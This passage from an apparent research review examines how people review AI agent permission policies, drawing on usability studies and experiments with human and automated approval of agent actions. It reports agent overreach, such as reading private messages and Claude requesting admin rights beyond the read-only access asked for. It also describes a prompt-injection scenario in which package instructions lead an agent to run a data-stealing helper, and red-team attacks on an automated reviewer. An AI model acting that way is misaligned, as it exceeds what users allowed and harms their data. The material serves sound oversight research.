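Someone reading a list of rules has to work out what the rules do together. Suppose one rule lets the agent email anyone at Ana's company and another forbids emailing contractors. Whether the agent can email a contractor there depends on which rule wins, and this varies between systems. *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2009) compared two methods for resolving such conflicts. In one, the more specific rule wins and a ban breaks any tie. The other is the method in Windows, which sometimes puts the ban first.

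A grid shows the outcome of a policy but not the reasoning behind it. *Expandable Grids*, a project page from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, describes a grid for file permissions with files and folders down one side. Users can expand or contract each axis to see more or less detail, and each cell shows the combined effect of all the rules.

In *Expandable grids for visualizing and authoring computer security policies*, Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2008) compared the expandable grid with the file-permissions screen in Windows XP. They report that in a study with 36 people, the grid "vastly outperformed" the Windows screen on a broad range of tasks. Bauer (2009) writes in *Why Usability Can't Be Just Skin Deep* that the tasks included viewing and changing both small and large policies.

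This is good evidence that grids help people set file permissions. It is weaker evidence about review, because viewing or changing a policy on request is different from noticing unprompted that a policy is wrong. The grid was also compared with one particular screen, so the result doesn't show that a grid works better than a short list of well-written rules.

### Concrete cases

People can also judge a policy by what it would do in particular situations. Nadkarni, Jha and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Policy by Example* with eight graduate students from a security research lab. Each student described situations involving their own phone data, such as a photo taken at home, and decided whether to allow or deny each of five kinds of export, such as copying the data to an employer's cloud storage. Together they described 246 situations and made 1,230 decisions.

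Three months later, the students checked their decisions in a spreadsheet and found 16 errors. Software then looked for decisions that clashed with those for the most similar situations and suggested changing them. For example, if a student had denied exports of photos and documents created at home but allowed exports of memos created there, the software would suggest denying memos too. The student could agree or say that memos were an exception. The students agreed that another 80 decisions were errors.

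If those 96 were the only errors, the students had found only 17% of them by themselves. This probably exaggerates the advantage of the suggestions, because students always saw them after the spreadsheet review, nobody independently knew which decisions were wrong, and some students may have agreed simply because the software proposed a change. But even if only half of the 80 were real errors, the spreadsheet review would have caught 29%, which is low for trained people checking their own choices.

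The software also used the students' decisions to predict what they would want in new situations. It was right 76% of the time, compared with 71% for always predicting the student's most common decision. Cases therefore seem more useful for checking a policy than for writing one.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, studied the use of test cases to choose among model-written solutions. They gave 15 programmers three small programming tasks, each with five candidate solutions, and asked them to find the only correct one. For one task, the programmers saw only the candidates. For another, the software first showed two test cases, each pairing an input with a result, and asked whether the result was right. For the remaining task, the programmers had to supply the result themselves. In both versions with tests, the software removed candidates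 that contradicted the programmers' answers.

| | No test cases | Judge a stated result | Supply the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks answered correctly | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Self-reported mental load, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The improvement in accuracy was statistically significant only when programmers judged a stated result. Both versions with test cases significantly reduced programmers' reported mental load, but the differences in time were not significant. Part of the gain probably came from having fewer candidates to check, since correct answers removed one or two of the five. A user approving a single compiled policy wouldn't have that advantage, though software could generate several policies and narrow them down in the same way.

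One task helps explain why supplying results was harder. A function had to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from zero. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 and asked whether it was right said yes, but half of those who had to supply the answer said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the assistant had shown it. In another task, though, the assistant gave wrong results for both tests, and everyone who had to judge them noticed.

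When someone answered a question wrong, the software removed the correct solution. The researchers conclude that people need a way to skip a question. People reviewing a policy need one too. One of the students in the phone-data study couldn't decide about some emails without knowing who would receive them. "May the agent email a colleague of Ana's?" is probably harder to answer than "May the agent send the itinerary to Ana's manager?"

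### Who chooses the cases

A user who sees only cases can't catch an error that none of them touches. If c is the share of faulty policies that give a wrong result in at least one displayed case, and r is the chance that the user notices when this happens, the detection rate is c × r. If the cases reveal half of the faulty policies and the user notices 90% of those, detection is 45%, slightly below the rate at which the programmers caught incorrect assertions by reading them. Even if the user noticed every wrong result, detection would be only 50%.

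When the cases miss the error, the user sees only correct outcomes. This may be worse than seeing no cases, because the user seems to have tested the policy and so has less reason to read it.

Fakhoury and colleagues' experiment measured r but not c, because the researchers chose tests that would expose some of the faulty candidates. In normal use, a model writes the tests and software picks the ones that best separate the candidates. The software runs each test on every candidate and scores the test by dividing the smaller of the pass and fail counts by the larger. A test that one candidate passes and two fail scores 1/2, and a test that all of them pass scores 0.

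Suppose a model writes ten policies from the Lisbon request. If six let the agent email Ana's manager and four don't, that case scores 0.67 and is a good one to ask the user about. But if all ten limit each payment instead of the total, the case with a $390 ticket followed by $120 for a bag and a seat scores 0, and the user never sees it. The method detects only disagreement between the policies, so it misses mistakes that the model makes every time.

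Users could choose the cases themselves, but they are unlikely to think of a passport if they didn't think of it when they wrote the request. The software in the phone-data study only questioned situations the students had already described. Nadkarni and colleagues acknowledge that a person's examples can be perfectly consistent and still contain errors.

A fixed list of cases has the opposite weakness, because it would miss many situations particular to one person. In that study, more than 76% of the 246 situations came from only one student each, and only seven appeared in all eight students' lists, although the students worked in the same lab. A fixed list would still be useful for sensitive matters that concern almost everyone, such as identity documents, bank details and messages to strangers. A good screen would probably combine a few of these with cases on which the candidate policies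 disagree.

### Comparing two versions

Software can also find the revealing cases by comparing two sets of rules. *Understanding Trigger-Action Programs Through Novel Visualizations of Program Differences* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applies this to home automation rules such as "if Alice falls asleep, lock the front door". Two sets of rules can look different and do the same thing, or look almost the same and differ in one important situation. In the paper's running example, a small change in wording determines whether somebody can unlock the door while Alice is asleep during the day.

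The software lists every possible state of the relevant devices and people, such as "Alice asleep, door locked", and every event that can happen in each state, so nobody has to choose which cases to compare. It then works out what each version would do and shows only the situations in which the results differ. The largest comparison in the study involved 128 states and took eight seconds on a laptop.

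The researchers assigned 107 people to one of five displays and gave everyone six tasks, such as deciding which version of a program met a stated goal.

| Display | What people saw |
|---|---|
| Rules | Each version's rules, one version at a time |
| Text comparison | Both sets of rules side by side, with differences in wording highlighted |
| Flowcharts | The situations in which two versions produce different outcomes |
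| Questions | The same situations, with the user choosing the outcome they want |
| Patterns | What each version guarantees, such as "the door will always be locked" |

People solved 2.9 of the six tasks on average. Those who saw flowcharts or questions solved significantly more than those who saw any of the other three displays. Their advantage over people who saw the rules or the text comparison came from the complex tasks. For short programs, reading the rules worked about as well, and Zhao and colleagues recommend just showing the rules then.

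The Lisbon policy is short by their standard, with five lines and at most one limit in each, so their result is less encouraging than it first appears. Comparing outcomes helped people follow rules that interact, whereas the payment error is in a single rule that is easy to read and easy to misinterpret. A comparison would still show the two interpretations side by side, but nobody has tested whether that is enough.

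The comparison also needs a baseline. For a permission policy, this could be a minimal default, the narrowest policy that would still complete the task. AC4A already does a similar comparison when it decides whether an action may run. It calls a function, supplied by each application, that subtracts the access an agent has from the access it needs and returns the remainder. If an agent needs three labelled items and has permission for one, the function returns the other two. The same subtraction could list everything a compiled policy allows beyond the default. However, AC4A lets these functions overstate the remainder, which is safe for blocking actions but would add false differences to a review screen.

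An empty comparison is also risky. In the simplest home-automation task, there were no patterns to display. Although the display made this explicit, some people thought it was broken, and a few concluded that the two programs were the same. If a policy screen shows no differences from the default, users will probably take this as a sign that the policy is sound, even if both have the same fault.

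### Questions before approval

Most of these displays let a user approve without engaging with them. The questions display asked for an answer in every situation and then reported how often each version matched those answers. People using it took no longer overall than the others and found the tasks less demanding than people who read the rules did. When there were 27 versions to choose from, they did better than people with flowcharts, who could compare only two at a time.

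In one task, an experimental error meant that this display showed only 7 of the 21 relevant situations, yet people who used it still did better than those who saw the rules. The goal was to have only one of several devices on at a time, so many different situations could reveal a bad version. A short list of questions can work when a flaw affects many cases.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested a more general version of this idea with 199 people who made decisions with an AI's help. Three designs that forced people to engage with the AI's suggestion before relying on it reduced over-reliance compared with two ordinary ways of explaining the suggestion. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others did.

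A policy screen could ask "May the agent send the itinerary to Ana's manager?" before showing any rules, and then compare the user's answer with the policy. Users wouldn't have to interpret the rules, and the wording of the rules couldn't influence their answers. However, this would check only the cases that somebody had thought to ask about.

### Preferences and timing

Buçinca and colleagues' ratings suggest that designers who ask users which format they like could choose the wrong one. In other experiments, people's opinions also didn't match their accuracy. Participants in the robot experiment preferred English rules but didn't judge them significantly more accurately. In the home-automation study, the choice of display clearly affected how many answers were right, but it didn't significantly change people's confidence in their answers or their ratings of the display's helpfulness and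 general usability.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues on when to ask for confirmation. The 48 participants preferred checkpoints during a task to confirming everything at the end, which is what existing systems ask for. The preference makes sense, since someone who finds a mistake early has less work to redo. But it doesn't establish that people catch more errors at checkpoints, and the experiment did not test approving a policy before the agent starts.

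Some errors are easier to see before the task and others during it. A user can see beforehand that the recipient rule is too broad, and should catch it then because an email is hard to take back. The payment error is easier to see when the agent has spent $390 and is about to pay another $120, if the checkpoint shows both amounts. Confirmation at the end would come too late to stop the email or the payment, unless the agent could prepare the whole trip without paying or sending anything.

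### The Lisbon policy in four formats

The following comparison is based on what each format shows on screen. It is not an experimental result, and reviewers may not notice everything that is visible.

An accurate summary of the rules might say:

> The agent may book flights to Lisbon, pay charges under $400, email people at Ana's company and read your inbox.

This lets a reader who compares each phrase with the request spot the recipient and inbox errors. "Charges under $400" is accurate but sounds like the limit the user asked for, and nothing mentions the passport.

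A grid would break access down further.

| | Read | Email | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline's messages in the inbox | Yes | | |
| All other messages in the inbox | Yes | | |
| Passport details | No | | |
| Ana | | Yes | |
| Everyone else at Ana's company | | Yes | |
| People outside the company | | No | |
| Any charge under $400 | | | Yes |
| Any charge of $400 or more | | | No |

The passport error is visible only because the grid has a row for passports. Software that built the rows from the rules alone would leave that row out. The payment error is still hard to see, because a yes-or-no cell for a single charge doesn't show the total of several charges.

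Concrete cases can expose all four errors:

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Email the itinerary to Ana | Allowed |
| Forward a message about your salary to Ana's manager | Allowed |
| Pay $390 for the ticket, then $120 for a bag and a seat | Allowed |
| Open a message from your doctor | Allowed |
| Give the airline your passport number | Blocked |

These cases work so well because whoever wrote them already knew the errors. Without the third row, the payment error disappears from view.

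A comparison with a minimal default looks like this:

| | Minimal default | Proposed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | $400 in total | Any number, each under $400 |
| Email | Ana only | Anyone at Ana's company |
| Mail the agent can read | The airline's confirmation | The whole inbox |

This is the only one of the four that clearly shows the payment error without a specially chosen case. It depends on a good default. If the same model wrote the default from the same request, the default might also limit each payment, and the first row would disappear. The passport appears only if the default allows the agent to read passport details, as a developer's template for international flights might.

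| Format | Payment error | Recipient error | Inbox error | Passport error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Hidden | Visible | Visible | Hidden |
| Grid | Hidden | Visible | Visible | Visible if there is a passport row |
| Concrete cases | Visible if a case has two payments | Visible if a case emails a colleague | Visible if a case opens unrelated mail | Visible if a case involves a passport |
| Comparison with a minimal default | Visible if the default limits the total | Visible | Visible | Visible if the default includes the passport |

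The comparison and the cases complement each other. A comparison is systematic but inherits any mistakes in its default, while a fixed case about identity documents would reveal the passport error regardless of the default.

### Evidence for each format

| Format | Best evidence | Cost in time | Errors it exposes | Tested on permission policies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-English summary | No significant gain in accuracy over formulas in the robot experiment | About 20 seconds more per assertion when programmers had exact comments | Access that is obviously too broad | No |
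| Grid | Reeder and colleagues: much better than the Windows XP screen, 36 people | Grows with the number of rows | Combined effects of several rules | Yes, for file permissions |
| Concrete cases | Fakhoury and colleagues: 84% correct, against 40% without cases | No significant difference | Any error that a displayed case touches | Partly: Nadkarni and colleagues had people check their own decisions |
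| Comparison of versions | Zhao and colleagues: more correct answers on complex tasks, 107 people | No significant difference | Anything broader or narrower than the other version | No |
| Questions before approval | Less over-reliance in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, 199 people | No significant difference in the home-automation study | Conflicts between the rules and the user's answers | No |
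| Confirmation during the task | Preferred by 48 people to confirmation at the end, with no measure of errors caught | One interruption per checkpoint | Errors that depend on actual amounts and recipients | No |

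## Experiments with AI agents: approving single actions and setting standing rules

Two experiments from August 2026 had people supervise an AI agent and counted how many bad actions they stopped. One compared standing rules with approving every action, and the other planted a single dangerous command among ordinary prompts. Both required people to judge what an agent should be allowed to do, as policy review does, but neither asked them to review a compiled policy.

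### One scripted day under three designs

For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan recruited 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Eleven were necessary for the day's goals, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as adding $12 of travel insurance or reading the user's private messages. Each action's description gave the data, recipient or amount involved in plain language.

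One group approved or denied all 18 actions. For a second group, an automated reviewer first compared each action with the task, let eight run, and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven overreach actions. A third group set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

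| | Approve every action | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People with standing rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for the action and day order, Yan estimates that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved actions one at a time, with a plausible range of 8 to 32. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer, but that gap was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons.

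People who decided on every action allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, a false rejection rate of about 6%, and detected about 60% of the overreaching ones. They did much better than the programmers did with model-written assertions. Still, overreach was so common in this experiment that it made up about 21% of the actions they allowed.

Standing rules reduced prompts by about 40%, but it is unclear whether they saved time overall. Prompts took up about 98 of the 129 seconds, leaving roughly 31 for setting four rules. Yan expects the rules to save more time on busier days, since people set them only once.

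### Why the rules settled so little

Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories, which postpones every decision the rules cover.

Part of the problem was that each category (spending, sending and deleting) included both necessary and unwanted actions. "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride, and "allow" would have let the assistant buy a $25 lounge pass. Before the task, participants had said how they wanted an assistant to handle two examples from each category. Their two answers differed in 66 cases, and the rule was "ask" in 53 of those, which makes sense when a single rule has to cover both examples.

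However, coarse categories don't explain everything. In 22 cases, people had answered "allow" to both examples or "never" to both, but they set the matching rule in only 11. All the private-information actions that day were overreach, so "never" wouldn't have blocked anything legitimate, but 23 of 35 people still chose "ask". That was reasonable, since they couldn't have known this in advance.

A compiled policy might do better here, because a model can write a narrower rule, such as "pay for the airport ride and buy nothing else", with no extra effort from the user. But the user then has to check that rule. Yan's participants never had to do this because they wrote their own rules, which were so simple that there was little to misread.

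### What happened at the prompts

The 35 people with standing rules faced 245 overreach actions in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 triggered runtime prompts, and people approved 133 of them.

If they had approved these prompts at the 40.3% rate of the people who decided on every action, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than that group did. So the rules themselves did little harm, and the gap between the groups came from how people answered the prompts.

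"Never" rules may have blocked the actions people were most suspicious of before any prompt appeared, but this can't account for the gap. Even if all 31 blocked actions count as refusals and the 15 automatic ones as approvals, people with standing rules let through 60% of the overreach, compared with 40% for people who reviewed each action.

Fatigue doesn't seem to explain it either, since people with rules saw fewer prompts. Nor does the low-prevalence effect, because overreach made up 52% of their prompts, compared with 39% in the group that decided on everything. Yan's experiment can't identify the cause. Perhaps a request feels safer when the user's own rule triggered it, because the safeguard appears to be working. Someone who chose "ask" over "never" may also have expected to approve some requests.

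The pattern held for each of the seven actions.

| Overreach action | Approve every action | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
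| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Percentages are the share of prompts that people approved.

The insurance and the lounge pass resemble the bag and seat that the Lisbon agent could buy for another $120. Changing the Lisbon payment rule to "ask" would make the agent request approval for that purchase, but on these figures a large minority of users, and perhaps a majority, would approve it.

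Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. Yan defined overreach by what the assigned task required, and a traveller may be happy for an assistant to confirm the flight even if the task doesn't require it. Without the airport call, the approval rates at prompts were 32%, 40% and 61%, so the ranking of the three designs doesn't depend on that call. People also approved actions they had earlier said they didn't want. In 56 cases, a participant with an "ask" rule had answered "never" to a matching example before the task, and in 24 of them the participant approved the action anyway.

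In the group with the automated reviewer, people were asked to decide on the ten actions the reviewer was unsure about. These were all seven overreach actions and three of the 11 necessary ones, including the ride to the airport. People approved 46% of the overreach actions and let almost all of the necessary actions run. If the reviewer had blocked all ten instead of asking, no overreach would have run, but neither would those three necessary actions.

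After the task, participants rated their effort, uncertainty, sense of control, understanding of each decision, and willingness to use such a system. None of these ratings differed reliably between the three designs, and participants felt a high degree of control in all of them. A company that tested the designs by asking users whether they felt in control would therefore not have learned that standing rules protected them less.

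### How far to trust the 20-point gap

Yan first assigned participants to groups at random, but later recruited more people only for the group with standing rules. The gap was already 25 points before that change, so the later recruits didn't create it. But the earlier sample had only 16 people with standing rules, compared with 34 and 44 in the other groups, which is unlikely to be chance if people were equally likely to be assigned to each group. More people may have quit the version with the extra step, and those who stayed could then differ from the other groups despite the random assignment.

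The setting was also artificial. Participants earned $10 for about 11 minutes, and no real money or mail was at stake. The questions before the task also prepared them for overreach by describing an assistant that, without being asked, buys an optional add-on, posts a public update, deletes an old record, looks through financial accounts and reads private messages. These examples resembled six of the seven overreach actions. Nearly everyone approved the seventh, the airport call, though it was also the most harmless. Real users get no such preparation, so they would probably block less than 59.6% of overreach.

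The three designs differed in several ways at once, including when people decided and how many prompts they saw, so the results apply only to each design as a whole. The experiment doesn't show that standing rules are worse in general, and it provides little evidence about rules specific enough to settle a decision.

### From a rule to the tools it covers

Software also has to work out which of an agent's tools each rule applies to. In the experiment, Yan had fixed the category of every action beforehand, but a real system has to categorize tools that nobody has checked. Yan therefore tested a model on this task separately, using 120 tools from services that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets agents discover and use outside services. Three people labelled the tools by what they can do, such as send, spend or delete, and the model tried to match those labels from each tool's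 name, description and list of inputs.

Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions. On the other 100, the model got the complete set of action labels right for 69 tools and the main action right for 90. Across all 120 tools, the model got the complete set right for 73%, compared with 43% for matching keywords in the descriptions.

The labels matter less than their effect on rules. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action, the model's mistakes let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped and blocked 4% of those it should have left alone. Sending uncertain cases to the user lowered the first figure only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes, and raised the second to 7%. The model was also inconsistent. When Yan had it label ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels on different runs.

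The test deliberately included ambiguous tools, so everyday error rates may be lower. But Yan didn't test tools with misleading descriptions, which would probably raise error rates.

This is a serious problem for anyone reviewing a policy in plain language. A user could understand and agree with "never delete anything", and the software could still fail to apply it to a tool that deletes files. No summary of the rule would reveal the mistake. To catch it, the user would have to see a list of the tools the rule covers and know what they do. Conseca's policies avoid this problem because they set limits tool by tool, but they are longer and harder to read.

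### One dangerous command among many prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, users approve these actions through runtime prompts. In "auto mode", an automated reviewer checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

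The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a detection rate of 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. According to Anthropic, auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

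If a tester and auto mode both had to approve every command, detection would rise from auto mode's 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers added so little partly because they tended to miss the same commands as auto mode. They refused 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, instead of six.

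Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode stopped. If testers refused about 3% of ordinary commands, as Claude Code's users do in practice, a tester's approval reduced the odds that a command was dangerous by only 11%. Without those counts, it's also impossible to tell from this experiment how often auto mode would needlessly block developers' commands.

Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, about 17% early and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This looks like habituation, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. Either way, the decline explains only a small part of the result, because 83% of the testers who saw the dangerous command early approved it. Turan's simulated reviewer, by contrast, starts out perfect and then tires.

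### Reasons for caution about the 13.6%

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result. It built the reviewer that did well, and it published the figures in an announcement that it was making auto mode the default for many customers. The difference between 13.6% and 89% is too large for modest flaws in the study to reverse, but each figure is less certain.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose by approving a bad command. In the banking experiment that Bravo-Lillo and colleagues describe, people playing a role were twice as likely to ignore every sign of danger as people using their own passwords. Developers protecting their own files might therefore do better than 13.6%.

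It is also unclear how much the testers knew about commands. They are described as "paid professional testers" in the announcement but as "paid developers" in a chart caption quoted by Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Professional software testers don't necessarily write software, so some may not have understood the commands well enough to tell whether they were dangerous.

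Willison, a software blogger, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He worries, for example, about a software package whose instructions tell the agent that, before running the tests, it should fetch files with a helper program that steals the user's data. The command looks routine, so both a person and an automated reviewer could easily allow it.

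The 89% figure also depends on which commands were tested. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples designed to find its weaknesses. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after it strengthened the reviewer.

One of Anthropic's examples is close to reviewing a policy. An employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role that gave full administrative control of the account. Auto mode detected that the role allowed much more than the employee had requested. Claude's error was the same kind as the Lisbon inbox rule, and its detection suggests that an automated reviewer could catch some overly broad rules before a user sees them, though this is a single success that the company chose to publish.

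### Why the two detection rates differ so much

Yan's participants blocked 59.6% of overreach when they approved every action, more than four times the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment.

| | Yan, approving every action | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What people read | A plain sentence | A command |
| Harmful requests | 7 of 18 | One per session |
| Length | 18 prompts | Sometimes more than 50 prompts |
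| People's main job | Deciding what the assistant may do | A coding task |
| Preparation | Questions about similar overreach | No hint of what the study measured |

Nobody has varied these differences one at a time, so the explanations that follow are hypotheses.

Wording probably matters. A reader can see what will be lost from "Permanently delete an old work timesheet", but has to work it out from a command. `rm -rf build` usually clears out temporary files, while `rm -rf ~` deletes everything in the user's home folder, and the two look nearly identical to someone who doesn't know the notation. If this is the main reason, a compiled policy in plain language should be easier to review than a list of commands. But plain English did not significantly help people check the rules for simulated robots, so clear wording may help only when it states the consequence.

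The rarity of harmful requests could be just as important. Overreach made up 39% of the prompts in Yan's experiment, so participants soon learned that the assistant sometimes went too far. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session of mostly routine ones, so the low-prevalence effect could have made it easier to miss. Errors in compiled policies are likely to be rare too, because few people would use a system whose policies were wrong 39% of the time.

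Session length seems to matter less. Even early in a session, testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands, so long sessions can't explain most of the difference.

The last two rows of the table may explain much of it. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions about the assistant, like someone supervising a new employee. The coding testers had other work to do, and each prompt interrupted it. A user reviewing a policy for a Lisbon trip is somewhere in between, because they aren't in the middle of another task, but they want to book a flight and the review delays that.

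### Simulated users and rules made from past decisions

Yan suggests that software could learn from repeated decisions under an "ask" rule. For instance, if a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the software could propose a rule that allows messages to that person and asks about everyone else. The user would then be reviewing a rule they hadn't written, so it is again unclear whether they would notice a bad one.

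In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) present a system for comparing designs like this. They built six permission assistants that each involve the user differently, and tested them in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. One assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule. As Yan describes the result, a rule that suits one case may not fit a later one.

Brigham and colleagues conclude that user input can greatly improve privacy and security, that AI help can reduce the effort of deciding, and that designers have to allow for permission fatigue. No assistant was best in every situation. With simulated users, researchers can easily compare many designs and find ones that fail when people behave in a particular way, but they can't learn how often people behave that way. A simulated user who always answers according to fixed preferences will make user input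 look valuable, whereas Yan's participants approved 24 of 56 actions of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have given people a compiled policy with planted errors and counted how many they found. Wu and colleagues asked people about imagined assistants, and Sharma and Grossman built a screen for reviewing generated permissions but did not test it on users.

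*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* reports the closest study. The 41 students and software engineers who had struggled with raw cloud policies repeated the tasks with a tool called PolicySummarizer. The tool converts a policy into a mathematical description of every request it allows, then extracts an exact pattern for the files that people can reach. This pattern can be thousands of characters long, so a language model writes a shorter one. Software scores the shorter pattern by dividing the number of file names that both patterns cover by the number that either covers, counting only names up to a maximum length. If the score is too low, the user sees the exact pattern instead.

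This check matters because the model sometimes gets the short version badly wrong. The two patterns matched exactly for 497 of 546 Amazon policies, but they had little or nothing in common for 27.

| Task | Correct with the raw policy | Correct with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| List everything the policy exposes | 25 of 41 | 41 of 41 |
| Name something exposed that shouldn't be | 29 of 41 | 35 of 41 |
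| Say what a revised policy adds (nothing) | 18 of 41 | 39 of 41 |
| Say what a revised policy removes (nothing) | 16 of 41 | 38 of 41 |

Everyone used the raw policy first, so some of the improvement could come from seeing the same task twice. The paper estimates this effect from the second task, where the improvement wasn't statistically significant and wrong answers fell from 12 to six. If practice alone halved the wrong answers on the other tasks too, about 33, 30 and 29 people would have been right the second time. The actual numbers were 41, 39 and 38, so practice probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

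This is the strongest evidence that a summary derived from the rules, with a mathematical check, can help people understand a policy. It applies less directly to finding errors, because the main question was what the policy exposed, and the summary stated the answer. Unlike the Lisbon user, participants had no goal to compare that answer with. The tool also describes which single requests a policy allows, so a similar summary of the Lisbon policy would show that the agent can read the whole inbox, but not that several payments can total more than $400.

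*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied people reviewing an agent's plans. In a simulation, 248 people worked with agents on six everyday tasks, including booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out, and the researchers varied how much people took part in each stage. Involvement helped people repair imperfect plans and mistakes during the task, but it also took a lot of mental effort, made people less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks made the plan worse. It didn't help people judge when to trust the result. The researchers think this may be because a plausible plan can mislead people into trusting an agent that is wrong.

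A plan is probably easier to review than a policy, because a plan describes what the agent will do, while a policy describes everything it may do. But a correct plan for the Lisbon trip would not reveal any of the four errors in the policy, and neither would a summary written from the user's request. Showing users a plan next to the rules could therefore make them more confident without helping them find errors.

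A direct test would have people state their own goal, show each of them several compiled policies in one format, and plant an error in only a few. It would need to record false rejections as well as detections, and check whether people's repairs worked. In AC4A, for example, two permissions can overlap, so removing one may leave the access in place, and the user has to notice this.

Such an experiment needs many participants because errors are rare. If each participant saw one faulty policy, distinguishing a format with a 50% detection rate from one with 65% would take about 170 people per format by the usual statistical standards. Comparing the four Lisbon formats would take almost 700 people, which is large for a university laboratory but smaller than Anthropic's study of single commands.

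## Usage records and interviews from people who use AI agents

The testers in Anthropic's experiment had none of their own files at risk. Usage records and interviews cover people doing their own work, which makes the stakes more realistic. But nobody has classified the approvals in these records as sound or mistaken, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

### What Claude Code's users approve

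Anthropic has published several figures on how people handle permissions in Claude Code, and each is a share of something different.

| Figure | Share of what |
|---|---|
| 97% approved | Prompts to approve a single action |
| 39% rejected | Plans that the agent presented for approval |
| 49.5% have written their own "allow" rule for shell commands | Active command-line users, June 2026 |
| 62% have switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | Users |
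| 25% begin with permission checks off | Interactive sessions |

Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate at 93%. Refusals may have fallen from 7% to 3%, or the company may have counted differently. Neither post gives the number of prompts or the period covered.

Anthropic thinks the high approval rate suggests that many people approve prompts reflexively. That may well be true, but the rate is weak evidence for it, because most prompts are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too. Most of the commands that users refused were probably also harmless, and the users wanted them done another way. The 13.6% detection rate among paid testers is much better evidence of careless approval.

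The 97% also covers only the prompts that people saw. Sessions with permission checks turned off show no prompts, and each click on "don't ask again" removes later prompts of the same kind. Users would probably have approved most of the missing prompts, so the approval rate would probably be even higher if the software always showed them.

The rules that users write themselves are the closest thing in these records to a permission policy, and many of them are nearly unlimited. According to Anthropic, 5% of users have a rule that allows any shell command, and another 43% have one that allows any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of the half who have written rules. The wording suggests all active users, which would mean that hardly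 anyone has written only narrow rules. Otherwise, about 24% of active users have a nearly unlimited rule.

Someone who adds the Python rule may only want to stop answering prompts about running tests. They may not realise how much else the rule allows, or they may know and accept the risk. According to the earlier post, many users set up these rules for convenience, which is consistent with either explanation. The share of users with their own rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

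### What happened in flagged sessions

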